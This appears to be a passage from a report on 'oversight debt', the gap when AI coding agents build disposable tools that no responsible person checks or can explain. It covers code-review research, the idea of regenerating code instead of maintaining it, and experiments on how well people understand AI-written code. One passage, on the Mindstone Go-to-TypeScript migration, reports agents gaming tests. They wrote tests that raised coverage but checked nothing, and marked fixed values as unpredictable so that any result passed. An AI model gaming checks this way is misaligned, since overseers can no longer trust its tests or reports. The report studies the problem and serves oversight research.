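# Oversight debt from disposable software written by AI agents

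## What disposable software is and why code gets reviewed

Disposable software is a program that someone plans to use once or briefly, then delete or regenerate instead of maintaining. Programmers have always written throwaway scripts, but a tool with a web page and a live connection to company data could take a skilled person days. Companies therefore built few of them, and somebody usually remembered how each one worked. Coding agents, AI systems that write, run and change code over many steps with little human input, have cut that work to a few minutes of a person's attention. An organisation can now easily run more small programs than its staff have read. The resulting gap in its knowledge can be called oversight debt.

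### A dashboard for one meeting

Suppose a logistics manager wants charts of last quarter's late orders by region for a meeting on Thursday. The manager asks a coding agent for them and gives it access to the order database. The agent looks through the tables, writes a query to fetch the orders and a web page to draw the charts, runs both, and fixes whatever fails. The code scrolls past on the manager's screen as the agent works. This is the first chance for a person to read it, but a manager who doesn't program probably won't.

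The agent also writes tests, which are small programs that run the code on known inputs and compare the result with an expected answer. One test might feed in three invented orders, one of them late, and check that the chart counts one late order. A person could read the tests to learn quickly what the code should do. However, the agent wrote both the code and the expected answers, so a passing test may show only that the agent was consistent.

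In a team with ordinary engineering habits, the agent then opens a pull request, a proposed set of code changes that a colleague normally reviews before it is merged into the shared code. This is the one step designed to have a person read the code. Increasingly, a program reads it too. At Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, an automated Claude reviewer checks proposed changes for bugs and security flaws before they can merge, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026).

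The next chance to review the code is at deployment, when the program is put on a machine where people can use it. Whoever grants the dashboard a server or a database password could ask to see the code first. But if the agent already has permission to publish pages, it can deploy the dashboard without opening a pull request or asking a colleague to look. The last chance comes when the software breaks or needs a new feature. With a disposable tool, people may never read the code even then, because asking the agent for a new version is easier than opening the old one.

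For comparison, *Optimizing a 200,000-line Python codebase overnight with Gemini 4 Argon* (Weale, Yang and Biernat, 2026) describes a run whose output engineers did review. A Google model worked unattended for 11 hours to find slow spots in one of the company's open-source frameworks, which has about 205,000 lines of code and nearly 17,000 tests. Two of the agent's optimizations shipped, and the engineers rejected four others in review. Six changes in a post that promotes a new model are limited evidence, but even with that many tests available, the engineers rejected more proposals than they accepted.

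### The two jobs of code review

The obvious reason to have a colleague review a change is to find defects, but review also means that two people know the code instead of one. Research on this second purpose predates coding agents. Bacchelli and Bird studied code review at Microsoft in *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review* (2013). They watched 17 developers and testers review code and interviewed them, sorted 570 review comments into categories, and surveyed 165 managers and 873 programmers.

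Finding defects was the top reason for review among 44% of the managers and 44% of the programmers. But only 78 of the 570 review comments (14%) concerned defects. Of those, 65 were about logical mistakes, such as a wrong condition in an "if" statement, and five were about security. Comments about tidying the code were twice as common, at 29%. In the next largest category, reviewers asked what a change was for and the code's authors explained it.

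All but one of the interviewees mentioned learning as a reason for review, although the interviewers didn't ask about it. One senior developer thought less of a review if the reviewer learned nothing new about that area of the code. A manager wanted review to produce "backup developers" for parts that only one or two experts understood. Managers also valued review because it kept people from changing the code in secret. In the survey, these motives ranked well below finding defects. Knowledge transfer was the top reason for 8% of programmers, and team awareness was the top reason for 9%.

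The two jobs depend on each other, though. Programmers reported that finding defects requires more understanding of a change than any other goal of review. Most (82%) also said that reviewers who already know the files give different feedback, which they described as deeper and more likely to catch subtle faults. So the colleague who reads the delivery code this month is best placed to notice a problem with it next month. A team that stops reading code because defects have become rare, or because a program now finds them, also stops developing reviewers who know the code.

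The evidence that review spreads knowledge rests mostly on what people at one company said in 2012. Only 12 of the sampled comments were explicitly about teaching, and nobody tested what reviewers remembered a month later. The sample also included only discussions with at least two comments, which leaves out every approval given without comment. I read it as good evidence that experienced reviewers thought they were learning, but not as a measure of how much people learn.

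Both jobs take reading time, and there is far more to read now. As of May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merges, up from low single digits before February 2025, and the typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in April 2026 that AI generated 75% of the company's new code, up from 50% the previous fall (EconoTimes, *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code*, 2026). Google's engineers still approve that code, but their approval doesn't show how much of it they read. Anthropic describes human review as a new bottleneck, and *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) found the same among 718 firms.

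According to a footnote in Anthropic's article, company leaders' estimate that Claude writes 90% or more of the company's code includes scripts and experimental code. The more careful 80% figure counts only lines merged to production, so it would leave out disposable software such as a dashboard that an agent publishes without merging.

### Technical, cognitive and intent debt

The debt metaphor comes from the programmer Ward Cunningham, who compared shipping first-version code to borrowing money in *The WyCash Portfolio Management System* (1992). A little debt speeds development if the team pays it back promptly with a rewrite. Until the rewrite, every minute spent on code that is not quite right counts as interest. Programmers now use "technical debt" for the later cost of shortcuts in the code itself.

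In the 2009 talk *Ward Explains Debt Metaphor*, Cunningham explained technical debt as a disagreement between a program and what the team had since learned about its subject. The team's understanding was ahead of the program, and the rewrite brought the program up to date. With AI-written code, the program instead tends to change quickly while people's understanding lags behind.

In *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt*, Margaret-Anne Storey (2026) fits this newer gap into a model with three layers. The first is code, where technical debt accumulates. The second is a team's shared understanding of how its system works. Cognitive debt, which some writers call comprehension debt, is the gap between what people understand of their software and what they need to understand to work on it. Storey applies the term to whole teams over time, since no single developer ever understood all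 of a large system. The third layer holds the goals and reasons recorded in specifications, tests and decision records, and intent debt is the loss of these.

Storey's main example is a team of students building a product for an entrepreneurship course. By week eight, simple changes were breaking things in unexpected places. The students blamed messy code. When Storey questioned them, nobody could explain why they had made certain design decisions or how the parts were supposed to fit together, and they had not written the reasons down.

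In the model, each debt can make the others worse. A newcomer who finds no record of what a system is for will misunderstand it and write poor code, which the next person finds harder to understand. Storey expects AI to reduce technical debt in some respects, because agents can reorganise code and generate tests, but expects cognitive and intent debt to grow. Intent debt is especially hard to fix late, because a team can clean up messy code years afterwards but may be unable to recover a reason that nobody recorded.

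Some practitioners answered that this is just poor engineering discipline, and that clear specifications and rigorous reviews would prevent it. In a follow-up blog post, Storey agreed in principle but replied that AI makes adding structure so easy that even disciplined teams must deliberately slow down. Others doubt that people need that understanding at all, since managers have always relied on teams whose work they could not follow in detail. Storey leaves that question open. The comparison with managers seems weak, because a manager who trusts a team can normally ask the person who made a decision. An agent can read old code and describe what it does, but it cannot recover a reason that nobody ever gave. Storey's evidence comes from one class and practitioners' accounts, and the model includes no way to measure a team's cognitive debt.

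### Oversight debt

"Oversight debt" has no settled definition. In this report, it means software in use, along with its lasting effects, that no responsible person has checked or can explain. A responsible person is someone who would have to answer for the results, such as the logistics manager or the team that runs the order database. Checking doesn't require reading every line. A manager who looks up twenty orders by hand and compares them with the charts has done a real check. Someone who scrolls through the code but can't say afterwards what it does has not checked it.

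The dashboard shows how good code can leave such a debt. Suppose the company delivered 1,000 orders last quarter, and 120 of them arrived after the date it first promised the customer. For 70 of those 120, the carrier had set a later date and met it. The database holds both dates. The agent used the later one, so the dashboard reports 50 late orders, or 5%, although 12% arrived after the date customers were first promised. The code is tidy and has no bug in the usual sense. It passes every test because the tests use the same definition of "late". But the agent chose between two reasonable definitions, and no person knows that there was a choice to make.

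The meeting ends, and nobody deletes the dashboard. It still fetches new data every night with the manager's database password, and a colleague in purchasing has started copying the 5% figure into a weekly spreadsheet that helps decide which carriers to keep. Deleting the dashboard would stop the nightly job but leave the spreadsheet and the decisions based on it, which are the lasting effects in the definition.

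Technical debt hardly matters for this tool because nobody plans to change it. Cognitive debt, which concerns what people need to know to work on software, is small for the same reason. Oversight debt remains because people rely on the result. A company could therefore constantly throw away its code, never incur interest in Cunningham's sense, and still be unable to say where a number came from.

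Three situations are easy to confuse, and they call for different responses. In the simplest, nobody has read the dashboard's code, but the company knows the tool exists and can ask an engineer to examine the code later, provided someone has kept it.

A colleague may also have read the pull request, found nothing odd and approved it without understanding which date the query used. This is harder to detect than a missing review because the record shows a completed one. Bacchelli and Bird's interviewees said that when reviewers don't know the code, they look for obvious bugs, and that some comment on formatting while missing security problems. Asking the reviewer to explain how the dashboard counts a late order would expose the problem in a minute, while another approval would add little.

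Finally, the people responsible for the company's systems may not know that the dashboard exists. Software used for an organisation's work without their knowledge or approval is called shadow IT. If the manager is a capable programmer who read every line and can explain the choice of date, the tool carries no oversight debt while the manager is there to answer for it. After the manager leaves, the nightly job keeps running, and the database team has no reason to look for it.

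## What theory says is lost when code is replaced instead of maintained

Suppose the purchasing department now wants the late-order charts by carrier as well as by region. A programmer would once have added a grouping to the dashboard's code. A coding agent can rewrite the whole dashboard from a description of what it should show. In *Disposable Implementations*, Treude (2026) calls this regeneration, which means producing a new implementation from requirements, tests and other records instead of editing the old code. Treude considers an implementation disposable once a team regenerates it routinely, instead of waiting until the old code is no longer worth keeping.

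That definition covers more than tools a company means to delete. A company may want to keep its payment system for decades while agents replace the code inside it every few months. Planned replacement is older than coding agents. According to Treude, the programmer Martin Fowler told teams in 2014 that their best code might be code they would discard within a couple of years. Now an agent can write the replacement, even from incomplete instructions in ordinary language.

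### The case for regenerating code

Chad Fowler, a programmer and technology investor, made the case for replacing code instead of maintaining it in a series of essays that began with *Regenerative Software* in December 2025. He argues that programmers treated code as a durable asset because it was expensive to write and dangerous to replace, but that once a machine writes it cheaply, "preserving it at all costs becomes irrational". In his view, a company should protect what the system does and treat the code as something it uses up.

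Something still has to outlast the code. In *The Phoenix Primitives* (2026), Fowler uses a payment module to explain what a team should keep:

- a specification of what the module does, such as charging a card, handling a refusal and announcing the result in a fixed format
- evaluations, which are tests that every version must pass
- the module's boundary, meaning the interface and message formats that neighbouring programs depend on
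- a provenance record of which specification produced the current version and what prompted the regeneration

Fowler claims that a team can delete the code and get a working module back if it has all four, but not if any one is missing. Everything inside the boundary, including the number of files and what each one does, may differ each time the module is regenerated.

Regeneration could also deal with technical debt. Cunningham's remedy was a rewrite, which teams tend to postpone because it takes so long. If every change comes with a rewrite, shortcuts have less time to accumulate. Treude thinks it may be cheaper to generate and verify a clean version than to have agents work through years of shortcuts and possibly add more. The software company StrongDM has already released one tool without any code. Simon Willison's *How StrongDM's AI team build serious software* describes the tool's public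 repository, which contains only three files of detailed specification for users to give to their own coding agents.

Little of this theory is needed for one-off tools. The programmer who blogs as Ayende works on systems that last for decades. In *Using AI agents in long-lived software projects*, Ayende admits to usually not looking at throwaway code, and finds it easier to regenerate after six months than to change. But Ayende argues that long-lived systems now need more careful architecture, because a reviewer who doesn't understand how the parts fit together can't judge a change to any of them.

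Fowler's *The Deletion Test* (2026) asks programmers to imagine deleting all their code, generating it again, and deciding whether the new version is correct. If they would have to consult the old code to decide, then it was the only place where they had kept the requirements. Fowler calls regeneration reckless for a team in that position.

The logistics company would do badly on this test. If the manager gives an agent only the original request for late orders by region, the new dashboard might count lateness from the date the company first promised. The share of late orders would then jump from 5% to 12%, and nobody could explain why. If the agent also gets the old tests, the figure will probably stay at 5%, because the tests use the carrier's revised date. Good records make regeneration repeatable, but they can also carry over the oversight debt, which in this case is a choice that no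 person has ever examined.

### What programmers know about a program

The classic argument against relying on records is Naur's *Programming as Theory Building* (1985), which held that program text and documents are secondary products of programming. The main product, which Naur called a theory, is the programmers' understanding of how the program handles some part of the world. Someone with the theory can explain which real activity each part of the code corresponds to and justify its design. They can also recognise when a new demand resembles something the program already does, and so find a change that fits.

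Naur's main example is a compiler, a program that translates code into machine instructions. Group A had written a good compiler, and group B wanted to extend it to a slightly larger language on another computer. Group B received the annotated code, full documentation, written design discussions and personal advice from group A. In several major cases, group B still proposed additions that ignored facilities already built into the compiler, although the documentation discussed them at length. The additions would have ruined the compiler's simple structure. Members of group A spotted the problem at once and suggested solutions that used the existing facilities. Other programmers later took over group B's compiler without group A's advice. About ten years on, the original structure was still visible, but piecemeal additions had made it useless.

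Naur concluded from cases like this that a program dies when the team that holds its theory dissolves. The program may keep running and producing useful results, and its death shows only when someone asks for a change and nobody can respond intelligently. The dashboard was never alive in this sense, because no person ever understood how it worked. Treude quotes Piccoli's similar view that software "becomes legacy immediately upon creation" when an agent makes detailed design decisions without telling anyone.

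Yet part of Naur's argument supports replacing code. Naur thought no one could recover a program's theory from documents alone, and advised a new team to discard a dead program's text and solve the problem afresh. He thought this would probably produce a better program at no extra cost. But he assumed the new programmers would build their own theory as they worked. When an agent rewrites the code, the company gets a new program, but no one gains the understanding that Naur considered the point of writing it.

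Two cases and a philosophical argument are thin support for Naur's word "impossible". Group B's trouble shows that capable readers missed what the documents contained, but it doesn't prove that no document could have taught them. An anecdote in David Parnas's 1994 talk *Software Aging* points the other way. Parnas asked an undergraduate to document a program that no longer worked and whose author had left the country. The student had to examine every routine carefully, suggested some changes, and got the program working again. Reading code closely can therefore rebuild at least a useful part of what its author knew, if somebody takes the time.

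Parnas distinguished two ways software ages. In one, its owners don't update it as users' expectations change. In the other, people change it without understanding the original design, which Parnas called "ignorant surgery". After enough such changes, nobody understands the product, because the original designers no longer recognise it and the people who changed it never understood it.

Regenerating code makes updates easier and avoids layers of patches, because each version starts clean. But what Parnas called "ignorant surgery" does damage because the people changing the code don't understand its design idea, and an agent may not understand it either. A clean version written without that idea can repeat mistakes that the old design avoided. Parnas did not oppose replacement, and wanted every buyer of software to plan and save for it, as people do for a car. His remedy in the meantime was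 to write and review design documents before the code, because documents written afterwards are usually less accurate and cost more to produce.

Under Meir Lehman's first law of software evolution, which Treude quotes, a program that reflects some outside reality must keep changing or become less and less useful, until it is cheaper to replace it with "a recreated version". With agents, that point comes sooner. Lehman also predicted that software grows more complex as it changes, unless people work to control the complexity. When code is regenerated, some of that complexity may move into the records. Treude cites a warning from Servile that sufficiently precise specifications "start looking suspiciously like code". A specification that lists every exception in a payment system might be as hard to maintain as the code it replaced.

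Lehman also separated programs that have an exact specification, such as one that solves a defined mathematical problem, from programs embedded in some human activity. The first kind suits regeneration because a new version can be checked against the specification. The dashboard belongs to the second kind, even if it has only fifty lines, because what counts as "late" depends on what the company promised its customers.

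### A safeguard that nobody wrote down

Treude illustrates the danger with a service that other systems depend on. A new requirement changes how the service should handle failed transactions, so agents generate a replacement from the records the company has kept. The replacement passes its acceptance checks and goes live, but it lacks a retry safeguard that someone had added to the old code after an incident. The agents left it out because nobody had documented or tested it.

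Treude doesn't specify the safeguard, but suppose the service charges customers' cards through an outside payment provider. Years ago, the provider accepted a charge but its confirmation never arrived, so the service assumed the charge had failed and charged the card again. After customers complained, an engineer added a few lines of code to check with the provider whether the first charge went through before retrying.

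The written requirement is still only to retry failed charges up to three times. The tests use a simulated provider that always accepts or refuses a charge, so they don't cover a missing response. A replacement that retries whenever it gets no response meets the requirement and passes every test. The company discovers the loss the next time the provider's confirmations fail to arrive and some customers are charged several times for one order.

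The company had forgotten about the safeguard before it replaced the code. This did no harm while the old version ran, because the check worked whether or not anyone remembered the incident. Fowler gives the same warning in *The Implementation Remembers* (2026). Odd retries and timeouts of exactly 17 seconds can be all that remains of an incident after the report is lost and the people involved have left. An agent asked to clean up the code may remove them because they look like clutter.

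Ordinary maintenance can therefore lose the safeguard too, but a person has a better chance of noticing. If an agent deletes those lines during an edit, the pull request shows the deletion, and a reviewer can ask what they were for. A full replacement deletes every old line, so these few don't stand out. Fowler accepts that comparing two generated versions shows almost nothing about how the system's behaviour has changed, and proposes the provenance record as a substitute. That record would include the company's reason for replacing the service, but not a safeguard that nobody knew about.

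The agents in this example fail because they never saw the payment safeguard. An experiment in *Repair as Representational Work* (2026) suggests that models can keep a constraint through a rewrite if they have seen it. The researchers established a constraint in a conversation, made an unrelated request, and then checked whether the constraint had survived. It survived in all 15 judged trials with narrow requests. Of ten trials with broad requests, eight got past the first step. In all eight, the final module still handled money in whole units such as cents, and in seven of them the model had written out the whole module again along the way. However, the experiment used single files, and the constraint stayed in the conversation throughout.

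### Which software is disposable

How much such a loss matters depends on the software. In a 2026 talk that Treude summarises, Kanat-Alexander places programs on a spectrum from disposable to durable according to four factors:

- how bad the consequences are if the program fails
- how many people and systems depend on it
- how much it would cost to rewrite from scratch
- how much it costs to maintain

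Coding agents mainly reduce the work of rewriting software, according to Treude. A payment system still does as much harm when it fails, and just as much depends on it. Agents also remove only part of the rewriting work, because someone still has to verify the new version, connect it to the systems around it and move the stored data across.

Agents may also make maintenance easier, which weakens the case for replacement. Treude describes an informal experiment by Edwards-Alexander on a 17,000-line file that agents had written. After the file was reorganised, an agent needed 83% less input text to make the same change. A result from one file may not generalise, but it suggests that tidying old code sometimes helps agents as it does people.

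A program can also move along Kanat-Alexander's spectrum without anyone changing its code. On the day of the meeting, the dashboard had one user, and a mistake would have caused some embarrassment. Since then the purchasing team has started choosing carriers partly on its figures, so more people depend on it and failure has worse consequences. But a rewrite still takes minutes, so the manager has no obvious reason to stop thinking of it as disposable.

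Software is hard to discard once others depend on it, even if its code is easy to regenerate. In *Maintainability in the age of coding agents*, Ayende cites Hyrum's Law, the observation that with enough users, every observable behaviour of a system will have somebody depending on it, whatever the official description promises. Suppose purchasing's spreadsheet reads the late share from the dashboard's third column. No requirement mentions column order, so a regenerated dashboard could put something else there. The spreadsheet would then be wrong, even though the new dashboard matched every record the company kept of how it should work. Ayende adds that a rewrite from scratch throws away the days or weeks someone spent guiding an agent towards the right behaviour, and considers that guidance far more valuable than the code.

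Kanat-Alexander suggests designing software to be more disposable, for example by restricting its access to customer data or limiting what depends on it. The dashboard could use a password that only lets it read order dates. This restriction would limit the damage the dashboard could do, but it wouldn't settle which date defines a late order.

### Two published replacements

The theorists mostly reason from examples, and few trials have tested replacement. Treude discusses two. In the one closer to routine regeneration, Bartz-Beielstein deleted a 239-line module from a forecasting library in 2026 and had Claude Opus 5.5 rebuild it three times from records of the module's intent, past decisions, public interface and evaluations. All three versions passed all 37 evaluations.

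This result shows that the model could repeatedly rebuild one small module to a stated standard from one set of records. It can't show whether the old module did something useful that the evaluations didn't cover, which is how the payment safeguard was lost. The records the model used also included the evaluations. Treude asks researchers to study the risk of using the same tests to guide a regeneration and to approve it.

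The records ran to 805 lines, 453 of them evaluation code. To avoid maintaining the module's 239 lines, the library's developers would have to keep 3.4 times as many lines of records up to date. Some of those records would be useful even if nobody ever deleted the module. The ratio might be lower for larger modules, but one module isn't enough to tell.

The other trial, which Timson describes in Mindstone's *Can You Trust Code No Human Wrote?* (2026), was a much larger migration, done once. Mindstone's product ran on 86 small services, about 500,000 lines of Go that nobody on the current team had written. Agents replaced them with one TypeScript program of about 231,000 lines. The migration took about two weeks. Two AI models had estimated that a human team would need six to seven months.

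Mindstone treated the old system as the definition of correct behaviour, bugs included. The old code had no tests, so agents wrote them, and the team ran the same tests against both versions. The first attempt failed. Agents had to maximise coverage, the share of code that runs during testing, and coverage rose, but many of the tests ran the code without checking anything. One test supplied an invented reply from another service and never checked whether the program had requested it.

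The team deleted the whole set and introduced a new testing system. It recorded every call to another service, every database operation and every message the program sent, and failed any test that left one of them unchecked. Agents then looked for subtler shortcuts. They could mark a value as unpredictable so that any result would pass. In one service, 57 of the 108 values marked this way were the same on every run. The team added more automatic checks against these shortcuts. It ended up with about 7,500 tests, switched off the Go services, and reported no change in behaviour at the switchover.

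When the old and new systems pass the same tests, Treude concludes that they agree on the cases the tests cover. This seems right, and it is a narrower claim than Timson's, which is that the two systems behave identically. In the payment example, if no test makes the provider go silent, the old service never queries the provider about an earlier charge during testing. The testing system therefore has no record of that query, and a replacement without the safeguard passes.

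Mindstone had one way to find such cases. Its agents measured which parts of the old code never ran during tests and tried to write tests for them. This search could find a forgotten safeguard, unless an agent successfully argued that it was untestable. An agent working only from a specification has no old code to search. So the larger success depended on judging the new code by comparing it with the old, which Fowler's deletion test treats as a warning sign.

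The migration also did little to give people an understanding of the system. Before it began, agents read every source file and wrote reports citing specific lines, which models from three companies then checked. When Timson went on leave for surgery, the handover document was a file written for agents. Employees may have learned a lot from supervising the work, but the tests can't show whether any of them could explain how a payment or a customer record moves through the new program.

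A larger experiment tested what design documents contribute when an agent rebuilds a program without seeing its code. In *The Code of Theseus*, Sas, Mitrović and colleagues (2026) had language models reconstruct design documents for 29 Python libraries from a map of each library's parts and files such as its introduction for users. A coding agent then rebuilt each library. It received a list of the names the tests required and 30% of the tests. It also received either a short statement of the library's purpose or that statement plus detailed requirements and an architecture description. The researchers kept the other 70% of the tests hidden for grading.

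With only the statement of purpose, the agent wrote versions of the libraries that passed 33.7% of the hidden tests. With the full documents, which were reconstructed from code and were the kind Parnas distrusted, its versions passed 35.8%, a difference small enough to be chance. The documents did bring the structure closer to the original. On a scale from 0 to 1, the score for how well the new modules matched the old ones rose from 0.54 to 0.63, leaving out modules named in the agent's instructions.

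The low pass rates are weak evidence about the strongest agents, because the researchers used a small model and 69% of its runs hit the limit of 1,000 steps. The gap between the two sets of tests is more relevant to regeneration. The agent's code passed about half of the tests the agent could see, but only about a third of the hidden ones. Bartz-Beielstein reported perfect scores but had no hidden tests to compare them with, so nobody knows how large the gap was there.

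### How unreviewed tools accumulate

Both trials concern systems that somebody meant to keep. With disposable tools, the company can hope to delete the code before anyone needs to understand it. A simple model shows how far that hope is justified. All its numbers are invented for illustration.

If a company makes and deletes tools at a steady rate, then:

unreviewed tools in use = unreviewed tools made per week × their mean life in weeks

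Suppose employees make 200 tools a week and someone reviews 40 of them. If the other 160 last two weeks on average, 320 unreviewed tools are in use at any time, because new ones keep replacing the old.

If people never delete 5% of the unreviewed tools, perhaps because they forget about them, eight more stay each week, which makes 416 after a year. The other 152 a week still last two weeks, so there are also 304 temporary tools at that point, for a total of 720. The forgotten tools outnumber the temporary ones after 38 weeks and keep accumulating until someone removes them.

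| Situation after one year | Temporary | Never deleted | Total unreviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting assumptions | 304 | 416 | 720 |
| Reviews double to 80 a week | 228 | 312 | 540 |
| Temporary tools last one week | 152 | 416 | 568 |
| People fail to delete 1% instead of 5% | 317 | 83 | 400 |
| Output doubles to 400, still 40 reviews | 684 | 936 | 1,620 |

With these numbers, catching forgotten tools helps more than doubling the number of reviews does, which is why expiry dates and inventories look attractive. If output doubles while reviews stay at 40, the total more than doubles, because a smaller share of the tools is reviewed. The result depends just as much on the assumed two-week lifespan, which can only be measured from the histories of real code.

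The model treats all tools as equal, although a tool that can change customers' orders creates very different risks from one that draws a chart from public data. It also assumes that deleting a tool removes it from the count. But data written, messages sent and permissions granted outlast the program. If a short-lived tool emails 400 customers the wrong delivery date, deleting the tool won't recall the emails. If an agent creates a database account so that a tool can run at night, the account may still work after the tool is gone, and someone else could use it.

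Stored data can also carry one version's decisions into the next. Suppose the dashboard saves the share of late deliveries every week to draw a trend. The first version records 5% for ten weeks, using the carrier's revised date. An agent then regenerates the dashboard, and the new version records 12% because it uses the date first promised. The chart shows a sudden rise in late deliveries, although the deliveries themselves haven't changed. Neither version has a bug that its own tests could catch. To explain the jump, someone would have to know which date each version used, and by then the company may have deleted the first version's code.

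## Experiments on how well people understand code AI wrote for them

Someone who has to explain a program's output can either remember how the program works or figure it out from the code. Researchers have tested both abilities by having people produce a program with or without AI help, then asking them to find errors in it, answer questions about it or add a feature. People who let AI write the code often know less about it afterwards. But experiments that had people extend such code have not found that they did worse overall.

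### Finding errors in a program just finished

In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026) tested 35 students, academics and professional developers. In a crossover design, each participant wrote one small Java program by hand, produced another by chatting with a language model, and for a third only read a description of what it should do. The tasks were removing a line break from the end of a text, turning percentages into grades, and calculating an invoice. The researchers varied which task went with which condition.

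Each participant's two programs had to pass the researchers' tests. The experimenter then planted four errors in each program, and five in a ready-made third program that the participant had never seen. The errors, such as a plus sign changed to a minus or a reversed condition, let the programs compile but made them give wrong results. Participants looked for the errors without AI, by reading the code next to its description. They had not expected this task, because the researchers had told them the study was about code quality and efficiency.

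| Code | Errors found | Estimated time per error |
|---|---|---|
| Written by hand | 88.5% | 32.5 seconds |
| Generated with the model | 80% | 41.6 seconds |
| Unseen | 66.9% | 87.2 seconds |

The times come from a statistical model that adjusts for differences in task, order and experience. The gap between hand-written and generated code is barely statistically significant (p = 0.043), while the gap between generated and unseen code is much clearer. People therefore learned a good deal about a program by prompting for it and getting it to work, though less than they did by writing one themselves.

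Writing code by hand helped partly because participants remembered it. They said they recognised 59% of the errors they found in hand-written code because they remembered the original, compared with 34% in generated code. Oertel and colleagues accept that their test may partly measure recall. But participants who rated their understanding of a program higher found its errors faster, which suggests that the test measures more than recall.

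Producing a program took 14 minutes 31 seconds on average with the model and 24 minutes 41 seconds without it. Searching for errors afterward took only 30 seconds longer in generated code, but people missed about one more error for every three programs. For a program this small, the time saved is worth it if a missed error does little harm, but in a service that charges customers' cards, the harm from one missed error could far outweigh the ten minutes saved.

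Participants didn't use the time they saved to check the code. Screen recordings showed no obvious difference in how often they ran the program or its tests. Ten participants admitted checking the generated code only superficially, and one described the approach as "tests pass, zap, done".

### Answering questions about the code

In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) found a larger gap between two ways of using AI. They had 54 computer science students build a web page for a variant of tic-tac-toe. Half used a coding agent that edited their files, showed them each change to accept or reject, and summarised its work. The other half used a chatbot that couldn't see their code and gave only short, generic examples, so they had to write the program themselves.

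A language model then wrote 12 questions about each student's own program. Students answered from memory, apart from short extracts shown in the questions.

| Question | Coding agent | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Which of these functions and page elements are in your code? | 70% | 79% |
| Which of these two equivalent extracts is yours? | 59% | 96% |
| What is this extract for? | 63% | 86% |
| What would happen if this part changed? | 74% | 75% |

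Agent users were not much better than chance at recognising their own code. This may not matter much for oversight, because anyone who needs the exact code can open the file. They did worse at explaining what a piece of code was for, which is more worrying. In the dashboard, that would mean explaining why the query uses one delivery date and not the other.

The two groups predicted the effect of a change equally well. Balepur and colleagues suggest that the prediction questions may have been too easy, or that agent users still understood how the page behaved without knowing its code. If the second explanation is right, the loss is narrower than the paper's title implies.

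*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) tested knowledge of a tool rather than of a particular program. The 52 participants used Python regularly but had never used Trio, a library of ready-made code for running several operations at once. A randomly chosen half had a chat assistant that could see their code and write complete solutions. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for two tasks and then took a quiz without AI.

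The group with AI scored 4.15 points lower on a 27-point quiz, a difference of about 15 percentage points. (Anthropic, where Tamkin works, reports averages of 50% and 67%, a slightly larger gap.) The groups differed most on questions about finding bugs. Shen and Tamkin think this is because people without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them themselves. Using the assistant didn't save a significant amount of time, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to it.

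This kind of loss would matter even if a company deleted the program the next day. A developer who never learned how Trio handles errors will be less able to judge the next program that uses it.

Two smaller experiments found no clear loss of understanding. In *Faster but Not Wiser* (Qiao, Shihab and colleagues, 2025), 15 graduate students added features to an unfamiliar web application of 3,818 lines, first without the AI assistant GitHub Copilot and then with it. With Copilot, they finished the first part of the task in half the time and passed an average of 7.2 of the 13 tests, up from 4.2. They scored 48% on questions about the application with Copilot and 52% without, a difference that chance could easily explain (p = 0.59).

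A sample of 15 people is too small to rule out a moderate loss of understanding. Everyone also used Copilot second, when they already knew the application, which may have hidden a loss. Still, Copilot helped the students complete much more of the task without any measurable gain in what they knew about the code.

The other experiment, by Alakmeh and colleagues (2026), had 21 participants. According to Oertel and colleagues, it found no major difference in comprehension with and without AI. But participants who let the AI direct the work did well only while they had access to it, and struggled to answer questions about the code and to apply what they had learned to new tasks.

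### Changing the code later

A company may care less about quiz scores than about whether somebody can change the software when necessary. *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 151 people, 95% of them professional developers. About half added a feature to a recipe-finding web application, some with AI assistants (mostly GitHub Copilot, ChatGPT and the code editor Cursor) and others without AI. The remaining 75 each received a randomly chosen finished solution and had to extend it without AI.

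The developers who took over AI-assisted code did not do measurably worse than those who took over code written without AI. Their median time was 136 minutes, compared with 173 minutes for the other group. The difference could be due to chance, since the 95% confidence interval runs from 90 minutes faster to 38 minutes slower. The quality of the extended code was almost the same, at 8.49 and 8.44 on a ten-point scale from CodeScene, the company where Borg works. Tests covered a median of 70% of the code in both groups, and both groups felt about equally productive.

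The people who wrote the first feature with AI also took less time, with a median about 31% lower than for those who worked without it. That comparison is weaker, because the researchers considered people's preferences when deciding who would use AI. But there was no sign that saving this time made extra work for the next developer.

This is the best experimental evidence here on maintenance. The participants were mostly experienced professionals, the tasks took hours, and the researchers published their plan in advance. They also tested directly whether someone could change the code, while a quiz gives only indirect evidence of that.

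But the experiment could have missed a modest penalty. Borg and colleagues wanted at least 128 developers in the second phase and got 75, which gave them a 57% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. About half of all participants didn't finish in one sitting, so many of the times are their own estimates. The researchers gave second-phase developers only solutions that had passed the acceptance tests.

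The result doesn't contradict the experiments on understanding, because every developer in the second phase was new to the code, or, in Oertel and colleagues' terms, working on unseen code. The experiment therefore shows whether AI assistance makes code harder for a newcomer to pick up, which is a question about technical debt. It can't show whether the first developer could still explain the code. Cognitive debt could grow even if the code stays just as easy to work on.

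The amount of code is a separate risk that the quality score doesn't measure. One participant used AI to add 10,788 lines to an application of about 2,500, without adding any features beyond the task. About 90% of the new lines were comments, tests and a styling library. The solution got the second-highest quality score in the first phase, because the score is an average across files and doesn't fall as the amount of code grows.

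Balepur and colleagues tested how well students could extend their own programs. After the questions, all the students had 20 minutes to add coloured symbols, a reset button and a new way to win, with only the chatbot to help. Those who had used the agent did about as well as the others.

This average seems to combine a gain and a loss. The researchers estimate that starting from better programs raised the agent users' scores by about 18 percentage points, and that weaker understanding lowered them by about 20. These estimates rest on correlations, so they offer only a plausible explanation of why the groups scored about the same. But they suggest that an agent can help someone with the next change while leaving them less able to make it alone.

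### Why the results differ

Among people who had AI, quiz scores varied partly with how much of the work they delegated. Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of these people and grouped them by how they used the assistant. The seven who asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves averaged 65% on the quiz about the library, about the same as the group without AI. The four who had the assistant write everything were the fastest, at 19.5 minutes, but averaged 39%.

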